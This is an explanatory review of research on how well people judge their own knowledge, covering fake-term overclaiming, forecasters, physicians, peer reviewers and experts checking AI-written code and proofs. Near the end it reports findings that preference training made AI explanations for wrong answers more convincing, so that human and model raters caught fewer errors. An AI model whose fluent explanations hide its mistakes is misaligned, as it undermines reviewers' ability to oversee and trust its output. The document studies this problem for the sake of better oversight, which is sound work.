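In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) compared people's confidence when they were right with their confidence when they were wrong, across three fields including climate science and psychological statistics. Experts had a better overall sense of what they knew than nonexperts did, but they were no better, and sometimes worse, at recognizing what they did not know. So the pattern Bradley found does not depend entirely on people ranking themselves.

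Another way to test whether people recognize their own ignorance is to ask them about things that do not exist. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) did this in five studies with 570 participants, reported in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*. In one, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve of the terms were real, such as "inflation" and "home equity". The researchers had made up the other three: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit".

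People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The same happened in other subjects, and the effect was specific to each one, so people who thought they knew biology overclaimed in biology.

People who claimed to know fake terms might have been trying to impress the researchers. To check, the team warned one group of 49 people that some of the terms were fake. The warning made people more willing to say they had never heard of a term, but those who considered themselves knowledgeable still claimed to know more of the fake terms, such as "meta-toxins", than those who didn't.

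The last study gives the best evidence that feeling expert causes overclaiming. The researchers randomly assigned people to take an easy geography quiz about famous American cities, a hard one about obscure places, or no quiz. The easy quiz made people feel that they knew more geography, and they then claimed more familiarity with places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. The easy quiz can hardly have taught people much geography, so the difference must have come from how knowledgeable they felt, or from some other effect of having just recognized a series of city names.

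Overclaiming is closely related to confidence bias. Nobody can know anything about an invented term, so any claim to know one is overconfident. But the measure cannot detect underconfidence, and by itself it does not show how well people separate real terms from invented ones. For example, a biologist might rate "meta-toxins" a little higher than a novice does but rate the real terms much higher.

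Not every report of this research distinguished feeling expert from being expert. The Association for Psychological Science, whose journal published the studies, accurately referred to "self-proclaimed experts" in its headline. Fradera (2015), writing for the British Psychological Society, dropped the distinction in the title *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*.

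That title is probably wrong about people with real expertise. In a later article, *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) combined 17 of their studies and found that people who actually knew more about a topic were less likely to claim knowledge of invented terms in it. Their comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and an experiment that varied people's expertise, supported the same conclusion. The benefit was largest among people who regarded themselves as experts, who are also the most likely to overclaim.

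The researchers call this protection modest. They also found that knowledgeable people judged the terms more automatically, while others were more likely to think about them. They suggest that thinking about a term may give some people a false sense of familiarity. For example, a novice can work out what "annualized credit" might mean and then feel that he has seen it before. An accountant knows the real terms, so she doesn't need to work out a meaning to recognize that this isn't one of them.

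### Beginners who have just learned something

Training usually makes people both more knowledgeable and more confident in their knowledge. If knowledge reduces overclaiming and confidence increases it, a course's effect on overclaiming depends on which grows more. For beginners, confidence seems to grow more.

Atir and Dunning (2025) report in *Learning More Than You Can Know* that students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more familiarity with made-up finance terms than students who had taken a different class. They were also more confident that they could answer questions about those terms, even when they had an incentive to judge correctly. A class on psychology and law had the same effect, and two years later students still claimed more knowledge they couldn't have than the comparison group did.

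Students choose their classes, so the researchers also ran two experiments that randomly assigned people to a short training on GPS or on another topic. Those who learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real material that the training hadn't covered, even after the researchers accounted for their test scores. Atir and Dunning attribute this partly to feeling like an expert, and partly to a rough understanding of the subject that lets people invent a plausible meaning for a term they have never seen.

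Withall, Mensink and Rapp (2025), in *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text*, found that beginners did much better. Participants read a 1,141-word text about either natural selection or comets. The researchers adapted the natural selection text from a biology textbook. The first of three experiments had 229 adults with an average age of 40, after the researchers removed people whose college major suggested expertise in the topic.

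Reading about natural selection made people more confident that they understood it, but reading about comets did not have the same effect. The increase in confidence matched what readers had learned, as measured by a test on natural selection. Withall and colleagues call this good calibration, meaning that confidence was close to test performance overall. They did not study relative accuracy.

Warning readers that the topic was complex did not change their confidence, just as a warning had made no detectable difference to the students learning facts. A test before reading, with feedback on how much they knew, did help. A test score is harder to ignore than general advice to be careful, and readers had presumably based their first self-ratings on a vague familiarity with evolution.

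The two sets of results are compatible because the researchers asked about different things. Withall and colleagues compared readers' confidence with their knowledge of the topic they had read about. Atir and Dunning asked people about terms that do not exist and material they had not been taught. A beginner may have a fair idea of how much she has learned from a chapter and still be wrong about how much of the rest of the field it has prepared her to understand. People may also feel less expert after reading a short text than after taking a whole course.

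### Researchers who know how much is left to learn

*Experts' and Novices' Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines* (Hansson, Buratti and Allwood, 2017) tested the saying that the more people know, the more they realize they don't know. It surveyed 380 researchers and 401 students at Swedish universities. Its definition of an expert was much stricter than Fisher and Keil's, as all the researchers had a PhD in history, medicine, physics or psychology. In the first of its two studies, the researchers had an average of 22 years of research experience, and the students had spent an average of one year in their discipline.

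Participants estimated how much they knew of "everything there is to know" in various parts of their discipline, including what nobody has discovered yet. They also estimated how much of it anyone knows today. When judging their own knowledge, participants in the first study estimated how much they did not know, and those in the second estimated how much they did know. The table shows both as the share known. Its last column divides participants' own share by the share anyone knows, which gives the share of existing knowledge that the average answers imply they have.

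| Group | Own knowledge | What anyone knows | Implied share of existing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, first study | 30% | 48% | 62% |
| Students, first study | 19% | 43% | 44% |
| Researchers, second study | 26% | 45% | 58% |
| Students, second study | 16% | 48% | 34% |

Researchers said they knew more than students did, which contradicts the simplest form of the saying. They also did not give a lower estimate than students of how much their discipline had discovered. In other disciplines, researchers claimed to know about as much as students did (12% in the first study and 8% in the second, compared with the students' 10% and 9%).

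Hansson and colleagues could not test whether anyone's estimate was accurate, because nobody can count everything that physicists might one day discover. Also, only a fifth of the people invited to the first study completed it. But the last column suggests that the students exaggerated more. They had studied for only about a year, yet their answers implied that they knew between a third and nearly half of what anyone knows in their discipline, and that researchers with decades of experience knew less than twice as much as they did.

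## Clinicians, physicians and forecasters: calibration in working professionals

The Swedish researchers practised their disciplines for a living, but nobody could check their estimates of how much they knew. A diagnosis or a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, so psychologists can compare a professional's confidence with the outcome.

### A case history in four parts

Stuart Oskamp's 1965 study used the task closest to reading, and Glenberg and Epstein cited it in support of their own result. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Oskamp gave a written case history to 8 clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and 6 undergraduates. It described Joseph Kidd, a 29-year-old war veteran who had been a troubled adolescent. The first of its four parts introduced him briefly, and the other three covered his childhood, his years at school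 and college, and his life since then.

After each part, the judges answered the same 25 five-option questions about Kidd's personality and gave a postdiction for each answer, a rating of how likely it was to be right.

| After reading | Average confidence | Correct answers | Confidence bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 33% | 26% | +7 points |
| Part 2 | 39% | 23% | +16 points |
| Part 3 | 46% | 28% | +18 points |
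| Part 4 | 53% | 28% | +25 points |

Guessing would have got 20% of the answers right. Reading the rest of Kidd's life story made the judges 20 points more confident but hardly more accurate. Perhaps each part made Kidd seem more coherent, and they mistook this for knowing him. Answering the same questions four times may also have made them surer of their answers.

The averages combine all 32 judges, and eight psychologists are too few for a useful comparison with the students. Everyone also judged the same man, so a few misleading questions could have made them all look overconfident.

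*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviews a better comparison, which Oskamp made in 1962. He showed 200 personality-test profiles of hospital patients to 28 undergraduates, 23 trainee clinical psychologists and 21 experienced ones. They judged whether each man had entered the hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons, and gave the probability that they were right. All three groups were generally overconfident, the undergraduates most of all, with an average confidence of 78% and an accuracy of 70%.

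Oskamp later described the experienced psychologists as less confident than the others. Their caution was sensible, because experience had not made them much better at the task. After being taught four simple rules for reading the profiles, half of the undergraduates got 73% right, which matched the best of the experts.

On the easiest profiles, however, all three groups were underconfident. They got 87% right and were 83% confident.

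### Hard questions and easy ones

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff studied this effect of difficulty in their 1977 paper "Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?" They measured calibration differently from the reading experiments, by grouping answers to which people had given the same probability, such as 80%, and checking whether 80% of them were right. This is a form of absolute accuracy, but it applies to groups of answers because a single answer can only be right or wrong.

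A little knowledge improved calibration. When people tried to tell European children's drawings from Asian ones, or to predict from charts which stocks would rise, they performed at about chance and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. In another task, they judged whether a European or an American had written a handwriting sample. Those who had first studied ten labeled samples got 71% right, compared with 51% for those who had studied unlabeled samples, and were much better calibrated.

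Knowing more did not steadily improve calibration. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 50 psychology graduate students two-choice general-knowledge questions. The students who knew least were substantially overconfident on the hardest questions, and those who knew most were substantially underconfident on the easiest. The weakest students were fairly well calibrated on easy questions, with 85% correct and an average confidence of 82%, as were the strongest on hard ones, with 69% correct and an average confidence of 71%.

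Sorting people and questions by their results on a test can create part of such a pattern, because lucky guesses affect who counts as strong. So the researchers chose hard and easy questions from earlier results and gave them to two new groups, of 48 and 45 people. The pattern for difficulty was the same. Across 16 experiments and parts of experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People lowered their confidence on harder tests, but not nearly enough.

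Experts find the same test easier than novices do, so they may look less overconfident for that reason alone. The John Templeton Foundation gives a similar explanation for the advantage Han and Dunning found for experts, saying that the experts had more right answers to be confident about.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore removed the difference in difficulty. They suspected that people who have thought about a whole field may recognize where their knowledge of it ends. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. They got 76% right on both, and their calibration was also the same. These experts were still students, and the experiment did not compare their relative accuracy in the two subjects. But it is the most direct test of whether knowing a field improves absolute accuracy beyond raising the score, and it showed no benefit.

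### Forecasters who say 70% and mean it

Weather forecasters can be well calibrated. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions that he had labeled by how sure he was. Those he called almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, those he called normally probable 93.8%, and those he called doubtful 78.7%.

In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain, rather than labels like Cooke's. Their probabilities were too high over most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the forecasters were hedging, because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one.

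The United States began issuing probabilities of rain nationwide in 1965. From April 1967 to March 1968, the probabilities stated at sites across the country differed from the actual frequency of rain by an average of only three percentage points for the period just ahead and five points for periods further ahead. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American programs that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

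A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still be of little use. Allan Murphy showed this by taking apart the Brier score, a common measure of the accuracy of probabilities. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Murphy split it into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

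Uncertainty depends only on how often it rains. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often it rained on the days the forecaster gave that probability. Resolution is how much the frequency of rain differs between days with different forecasts.

Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Another gives 60% on five days, including all three wet ones, and 0% on the other five.

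| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 30% every day | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Says 60% or 0% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

A forecaster who always gives a 30% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, but can't tell a wet day from a dry one. That ability is called resolution, and it is the forecasting counterpart of relative accuracy. Real forecasters do better than this, but their resolution is weaker than their calibration. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that the National Weather Service's rain forecasts were relatively well calibrated and skillful, but somewhat lacking in resolution.

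### Physicians with difficult cases

Physicians looked much worse in a 2013 experiment by Meyer and colleagues, who asked 118 American general internists to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two more difficult. Like Oskamp's judges, the physicians received each case in stages, beginning with the patient's history and physical examination. At each stage they gave possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

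The physicians correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the more difficult ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the difficult ones, so it fell by only 0.8 points while accuracy fell by nearly 50 percentage points. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, confidence differed by 21 percentage points across about the same range of accuracy.

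That comparison is rough, because a rating of 7 out of 10 may mean "fairly sure" rather than a 70% chance of being right. Almost nobody diagnosed the difficult cases correctly, so anyone who gave even moderate ratings would look overconfident. Because the researchers did not test medical students or laypeople on the same cases, the results cannot show whether training reduces or increases overconfidence.

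Physicians' confidence still has consequences. More confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests. They did ask for more reference materials in the difficult cases. *Bold and Wrong*, published by CRICO, the insurer of Harvard's medical institutions, points out that a confident doctor reassures worried patients, so physicians may have reasons to sound surer than they should be.

### National security officials

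The largest recent study of professionals covers people who judge other countries' capabilities and intentions. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analyzed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending advanced courses in Canada, Norway and the United States and at NATO's defense college. Participation exceeded 90% in most groups, so the sample is not limited to officials who enjoy this kind of exercise.

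Each official estimated the chances that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as the statement that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Of the statements that officials thought were 90% likely to be true, 57% were true, and of those they thought were 10% likely, 32% were true. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) say that answers people think are 90% likely to be correct are typically correct about 75% of the time, though on different questions.

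The officials had some relative accuracy, since the statements they thought likelier were true more often, but their excessive certainty hurt their scores. An official who answered 50% to everything would have had a Brier score of 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.250. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have improved their scores by making every judgment less extreme.

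The officials in the study all came from the profession's elite schools. The 775 members of the public who took one of the surveys were about as overconfident as the officials, so careers in national security had apparently not improved this kind of calibration. Officials also tended to believe whatever statement they saw. For example, half of a group estimated the probability that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and the other half estimated the probability of the reverse. The two average estimates should have added up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs the sum averaged 110%.

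Officials spend less effort on a survey than on a real assessment, and Friedman presents the results as a measure of intuition. Other research suggests that this difference in effort matters. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts had made in their work, and found that the analysts were underconfident. The analysts and the officials differed in many ways, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the setting. But a survey may be a poor guide to how carefully professionals judge at work, and the same doubt applies to studies in which physicians diagnose written cases.

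### How far feedback explains the difference

The leading explanation for the forecasters' success is feedback. A forecaster records a probability of rain and learns within a day or so whether it rained. She gets hundreds of clear results a year on judgments of the same kind. A physician seldom writes down how sure he is and may never learn how a case ended. Patients sometimes recover despite a wrong diagnosis, and those who don't may go to another doctor. Friedman makes a similar argument about national security, where most officials receive no explicit feedback on their judgments of probability. He cites Philip Tetlock's finding that experts take full credit for judgments that turned out well and explain away the others.

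Forecasters cannot learn from their results until someone has decided what counts as being right, and even for rain this is not clear-cut. Forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, looked too high or too low depending on the length of the period and on whether a trace of rain, less than a hundredth of an inch, counted as rain.

Laboratory experiments support the idea that feedback improves calibration. In 1958, Joe and Pauline Adams had people sort pairs of words into synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words, and rate their confidence. After each of five sessions, 14 of them saw how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank for 13 of the 14, and by 48% on average. Among six people who saw only a count of their ratings, the gap grew by 36%.

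In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people much more practice, with 11 sessions of 200 judgments each and detailed feedback after every session. Participants improved a good deal, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

That speed makes it doubtful that forecasters need years of experience to become calibrated. People may mainly learn a correction, such as saying 75% when they feel 90% sure. Friedman's study suggests the same. Before the survey, a randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been and that almost all of them would have scored better if they had expressed less certainty. The group's average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and 91% of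 the improvement came from greater caution.

The warnings given to students learning facts and to readers of an introductory text did not have this effect. The officials' warning was more specific because it included how often people like them had been wrong and which way to adjust. The officials had received no feedback on their own judgments, so personal feedback is not the only way to reduce overconfidence.

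The history of weather forecasting also only partly fits the explanation. Forecasters were better calibrated in the late 1960s than in 1951, as expected if they had learned from giving probabilities every day. But a study published in 1974, with 7,188 judgments from Great Falls and Seattle, again found that their probabilities of rain were too high. Murphy attributed the better results to growing experience and to the setting, since they came from forecasters' real work, whereas some of the worse ones came from experiments. If he is right, even forecasters are less well calibrated when the task is unfamiliar.

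Forecasters and physicians differ in more than the feedback they receive. A forecaster answers nearly the same question every day and knows how often it rains in that place and season, so she has a sensible starting estimate. She also has a computer forecast to work with, although Novak, Bailey and colleagues found in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* that human forecasters improved on the raw output of individual models. A physician has to consider many possible diseases, some of which she has never seen. The cases also differed in how they were selected, since the forecasters' records cover whatever weather occurred, while Meyer and colleagues deliberately chose two difficult cases.

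No study has separated these causes by having some forecasters work for years without learning whether it rained. The training experiments make it likely that feedback is part of the reason forecasters are so well calibrated, but they do not show how much of the gap between forecasters and physicians it explains.

### From judging a case to judging a text

None of these professionals were judging their own comprehension. A forecaster who says 70% is making a claim about tomorrow's weather. Even Oskamp's study tested whether the judges were right about Kidd, and a judge could have understood every sentence of the case history and still drawn the wrong conclusions about him. The physicians and Oskamp's judges also made postdictions, which are usually more accurate than predictions.

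The effect of difficulty probably carries over to reading, because it has appeared in many kinds of task. If so, a specialist would tend to be overconfident about a demanding paper in her own field and underconfident about an easy one. The baseball readers fit this pattern, since they answered most questions correctly and were underconfident.

If feedback matters, years of reading should improve self-judgment less than years of forecasting. An engineer who misreads a paper may not find out until a design fails months later, if at all, and can seldom trace the error back to a particular paragraph. Professionals who review documents or AI output face a similar problem when nobody tells them which errors they missed.

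Better feedback might not help experts with relative accuracy. The officials improved mainly by making their judgments less extreme, and such a general correction would not change how a reader ranks texts by how well she understood them. To learn which of ten papers she has misunderstood, she would need feedback on each paper and some sign, while reading, that distinguished the ones she got wrong.

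## Expert reviewers looking for errors in papers and in AI output

An expert rater is someone trained in a field who judges the correctness or quality of work in it. Journals have relied on such people for decades, and AI researchers now treat their verdicts as correct. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, or come close to qualifying, mark more than 5,000 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. The researchers then trained one AI model on these verdicts and scored other models by how often they agreed with the human judges.

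Relying on an expert reviewer assumes that she has really checked what she says she has checked, but she may read a whole proof, find it clear and still miss the flaw. If she can tell which of her verdicts are doubtful, she can reread those proofs or warn the people relying on her. Otherwise, nothing will distinguish her wrong verdicts from her correct ones.

### Two judgments in one review

When a reviewer decides that she has understood the work and can stop reading, she is making a prediction, and students made such predictions badly when all the texts came from one field. Her confidence in the verdict she then gives is closer to a postdiction. In the 1987 experiment, postdictions were fairly accurate (a gamma of about .4) whether students had taken many courses or few. This suggests that expert raters have some idea which of their verdicts to trust, but no better an idea than novices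 have.

There is good reason to doubt the parallel. A student who can't answer a question usually notices, because she tries to recall the principle and fails. A reviewer who misses an error has no such failure to notice, because the flawed proof looks the same to her as a sound one. The students who searched short texts for contradictions in 1982 were in the same position as the reviewer, and most of those who missed one rated their understanding as high.

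This argument applies to approvals more than to rejections. A reviewer who rejects a proof can point to the step that fails and test her objection with an example. So if the argument is right, a reviewer's confidence should help predict whether a rejection is correct but do little to predict whether an approval is. Other people also stop checking after an approval.

### Referees and planted errors

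The oldest experiments on expert raters tested journal referees. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed that average. One group did not know it was in a study, and its results were no different, so the reviewers were probably not treating the task as an exercise.

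A larger experiment tested whether training helps. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a training session, some received a self-study package, and the rest got no training. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Individual results varied a good deal. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper.

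Training probably helped reviewers find more errors, but only slightly. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which reviewed trials up to April 2022, found only one that measured error detection, almost certainly this one. Trained reviewers found 3.25 of the nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.2 to 0.9 errors, and even a gain of 0.9 would leave reviewers missing more than half of the errors.

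Experience does not seem to predict who will review well either. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Academic rank and training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict better reviews. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, a statistical model using all the background information would have picked the acceptable one about 52% of the time. However, the journal had already stopped using reviewers who regularly did poor work, and the sample included no laypeople, so the study provides little evidence about whether medical training helps people review medical papers. It also relied on editors' ratings rather than counting the errors reviewers caught.

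None of these experiments reports how confident the referees were, so they show only error rates. Those rates may be too high, because referees don't have to list every error they notice. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one reviewer who had unknowingly received a paper with eight planted errors recalled naming three fatal flaws, which were enough to reject the paper, and offering to look for more if the editors wanted them.

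Another experiment, published by William Baxt and colleagues in 1998, suggests that stopping early is not the main explanation. They wrote a fictitious report of a trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and received 203 reviews. *Our system of Peer Review is flawed; how might AI help?* (Sullivan, 2024) reproduces the results. The table covers the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation about the paper.

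| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

The reviewers who rejected the paper listed the most errors, so they do not seem to have stopped as soon as they had grounds for rejection. The 15 who recommended acceptance had no such reason to stop, yet they found only about one in six of the major errors. This fits the argument about missed errors, since people approved the paper when they had seen little wrong with it. More worryingly, 68% of all the reviewers did not realize that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions.

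The reviewers were still much better at judging the paper as a whole than at finding its individual errors. Only 15 of the 199 would have accepted it as it stood, because a reviewer can reject a paper with ten major errors after noticing one or two. Suppose a reviewer has a one-in-three chance of catching each error, independently of the others. She will catch at least one of ten errors 98% of the time, but if an AI answer is right except for one wrong step, she will catch that step only 33% of the time.

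### Programmers who were equally sure when wrong

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested people on almost exactly this task and had them rate their confidence on each item. The 86 participants could all read the programming language Python, and 66% were professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Programmers use assertions to check that a program does what it should, and some researchers hope that people will review short AI-written assertions instead of whole AI-written programs.

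Each participant saw up to ten short functions, each with a plain description and an AI-written assertion about the function's result. They judged whether each assertion was correct and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. One function returns the items two lists share, without duplicates. Its incorrect assertion looks plausible but keeps duplicates from the first list. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right result is a single 1, but the assertion compares it with 1, 1 and raises an error. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognized that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it.

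Across all the functions, participants correctly identified 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, while guessing would have got half of each right. Because they also approved 51% of the incorrect assertions, their approval was weak evidence of correctness. If half of all assertions were correct, 59% of the approved ones would be. If 95% of an AI's assertions were correct, about 96.5% of those approved by one of these programmers would be.

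Participants' average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 whether the assertion was correct or not and whether they judged it rightly or wrongly. Kaufman and Murali found no significant relationship between confidence and correctness, so relative accuracy was probably close to zero, though they do not report a gamma. This is worse than the argument about missed errors implies, because participants should at least have been more confident when they rightly rejected an assertion than when they wrongly rejected one.

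It is harder to say whether participants were overconfident on average, because their confidence ratings were not percentages. They could not know which assertions were incorrect, so their confidence should be compared with their accuracy on correct and incorrect assertions together, which was about 61% if the two kinds were equally common. A rating of 4 does seem too high for that level of accuracy.

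Participants' response times help to explain why they didn't notice their mistakes. On average, they took 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly approved one. But approving a correct assertion took almost the same time, 103 seconds, so participants could have learned very little from how long an approval took about whether it was right.

In a smaller study, ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. In 12 of the 50 judgments, they relied at least partly on a feeling that the assertion seemed right or wrong, and 7 of those 12 judgments were mistaken, compared with 4 of the other 38. It may therefore be safer to ask raters how they reached a verdict than how sure they are of it, although the sample is tiny and the researchers chose the five functions for being unusually hard or easy to judge. The programmers also tended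 to test an assertion with a failing example after they had begun to suspect it, and only occasionally looked for one when the assertion seemed fine.

Accuracy did not detectably differ with general programming experience, skill in Python, practice with assertions or use of AI. The researchers do not report whether confidence predicted accuracy better among experienced programmers. All participants could read Python and most had programmed for one to ten years, so the experiment compares more and less experienced programmers rather than experts and outsiders. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people may not find the remaining ones as easily.

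*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports a survey of scientists who described an occasion when they had used AI to write code. Just over half mentioned running the code to check it, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned asking another person to review it. Their confidence in the check was not reliably related to how they had checked. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task without it.

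That looks like self-classification, because a scientist can think "I could have written this myself" without reading the code, much as some baseball fans judged texts from their titles alone. But nobody knew whether the code in the survey was correct, and scientists who are better programmers may also be better at spotting errors. If so, they were right to be more confident.

### Journal editors and junior researchers

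The clearest comparison of experts with less experienced raters concerns research ideas. For *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) recruited 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals, along with 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. The raters read short pitches, each giving the research question and theory of a published paper. They judged which of four journal tiers the paper had appeared in, and rated their confidence and their familiarity with the topic from 1 to 5.

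The editors did only moderately well. Their majority vote, excluding ties, picked the right tier for 42% of the pitches, compared with 25% by guessing. Their confidence barely correlated with whether their ratings were right (.056, compared with .095 among the junior researchers), and their familiarity with the topic correlated even less (.013).

The editors gave 384 ratings, so the 95% interval around their correlation is roughly −.04 to .16. This rules out a strong relationship between confidence and accuracy, but we can't tell from it whether editors judged their own ratings better or worse than juniors did. The correlation also reflects differences between people, so it is only an approximate measure of relative accuracy.

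Journal prestige is also a poor measure of a paper's quality, so an editor who thought a paper deserved a better journal than it got was not necessarily wrong. But the raters' low accuracy doesn't fully explain why their confidence was such a weak guide to whether they were right. Gong and colleagues also trained AI models on past publication decisions, and the models' confidence was higher when they were right than when they were wrong. The pitches therefore contained some information about which cases were easy to judge, and the editors' confidence hardly reflected it.

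### How often expert judges mark a flawed proof as correct

The olympiad judges seem to have been much more accurate than the programmers. They had clear instructions and often an official solution to compare with, and they could decline to grade a proof that was beyond them. Nobody knew for certain which proofs were correct, however, so Dekoninck and colleagues estimated the judges' accuracy from how often they agreed. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they gave the same verdict 90.4% of the time. If each judge makes a mistake with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

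0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

This gives *p* = 0.05, or one wrong verdict in twenty.

The formula treats wrongly approving a flawed proof and wrongly rejecting a sound one as equally likely. But the researchers found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Judges approved 43% of the proofs. If all disagreements arose this way and judges never rejected a sound proof, the same rate of agreement would mean that they missed the error in about 8% of flawed proofs, and that about 12% of the proofs they approved were flawed. "Correct" would then be much less reliable than "incorrect", and a model trained on these verdicts would learn to accept some of the errors that judges overlook.

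Even this may be too optimistic, because two judges who overlook the same subtle error will agree, and comparing their judgments won't reveal the mistake.

The judges did not rate their confidence, but they could mark a verdict as uncertain, and they did so for fewer than 3% of proofs. If 5% of verdicts were wrong, at least two fifths of the wrong ones were not marked as uncertain, even if every marked verdict was wrong. Judges probably used the option for borderline cases they had noticed, such as a small gap that might not matter, and they could not have used it to flag errors they overlooked. The project did not include less qualified judges for comparison, so it doesn't show whether expertise made judges better at knowing when to mark a verdict as uncertain.

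Mathematicians can avoid relying on a reader's attention by writing a proof in a formal language so that a computer can check it. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined people's assessments of a set of AI proofs, some of which had formal versions, and identified no surviving confirmed substantive error in the main results. But the audit points out that a formal proof establishes only the encoded statement. A person still has to judge whether that statement means the same as the published claim.

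That remaining job resembles the task the programmers did badly, comparing a precise formal condition with an intention stated in ordinary words. But mathematicians who study an important theorem have far more than two minutes, and many colleagues will look at the same statement, so we can't estimate their error rate from the programmers' rate.

### When the answer comes with an explanation

AI systems usually explain their answers, and an explanation might give a reviewer the sign of trouble that she otherwise lacks. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property error verifiability, meaning how well an explanation helps a person tell right answers from wrong ones. They measure it by first asking whether a rater judges the answer correctly without the explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups:

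- wrong answers that the rater had accepted
- wrong answers that the rater had rejected
- right answers that the rater had accepted
- right answers that the rater had rejected

The score is the share of answers a rater judges correctly with the explanation, calculated for each of the four groups and then averaged. Counting the groups equally prevents a rater from scoring well by accepting every answer. If an AI model is right 90% of the time, a rater who does this judges 90% of the answers correctly but scores only 0.5, because she misjudges every wrong answer.

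The 19 human raters were undergraduates rather than experts, though they had passed a test of mathematics and reading. Each judged eight answers to competition-style mathematics problems without an explanation and eight with one. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. The difference was four judgments out of 152, far too few to show that explanations do harm, but there was no sign of a large benefit.

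For the rest of the study, Zhu and colleagues used small AI models as raters, because they agreed moderately well with the students. Answers from more accurate models tended to be harder to verify, mainly when the answers were wrong. Training that rewards responses people prefer had a similar effect. Among wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that raters had previously accepted, the share they rejected after reading the explanation fell from 72% to 60% with this training. The researchers suggest that the training made every explanation more fluent, including those for wrong answers, and so removed awkward passages that might have made a reader suspicious.

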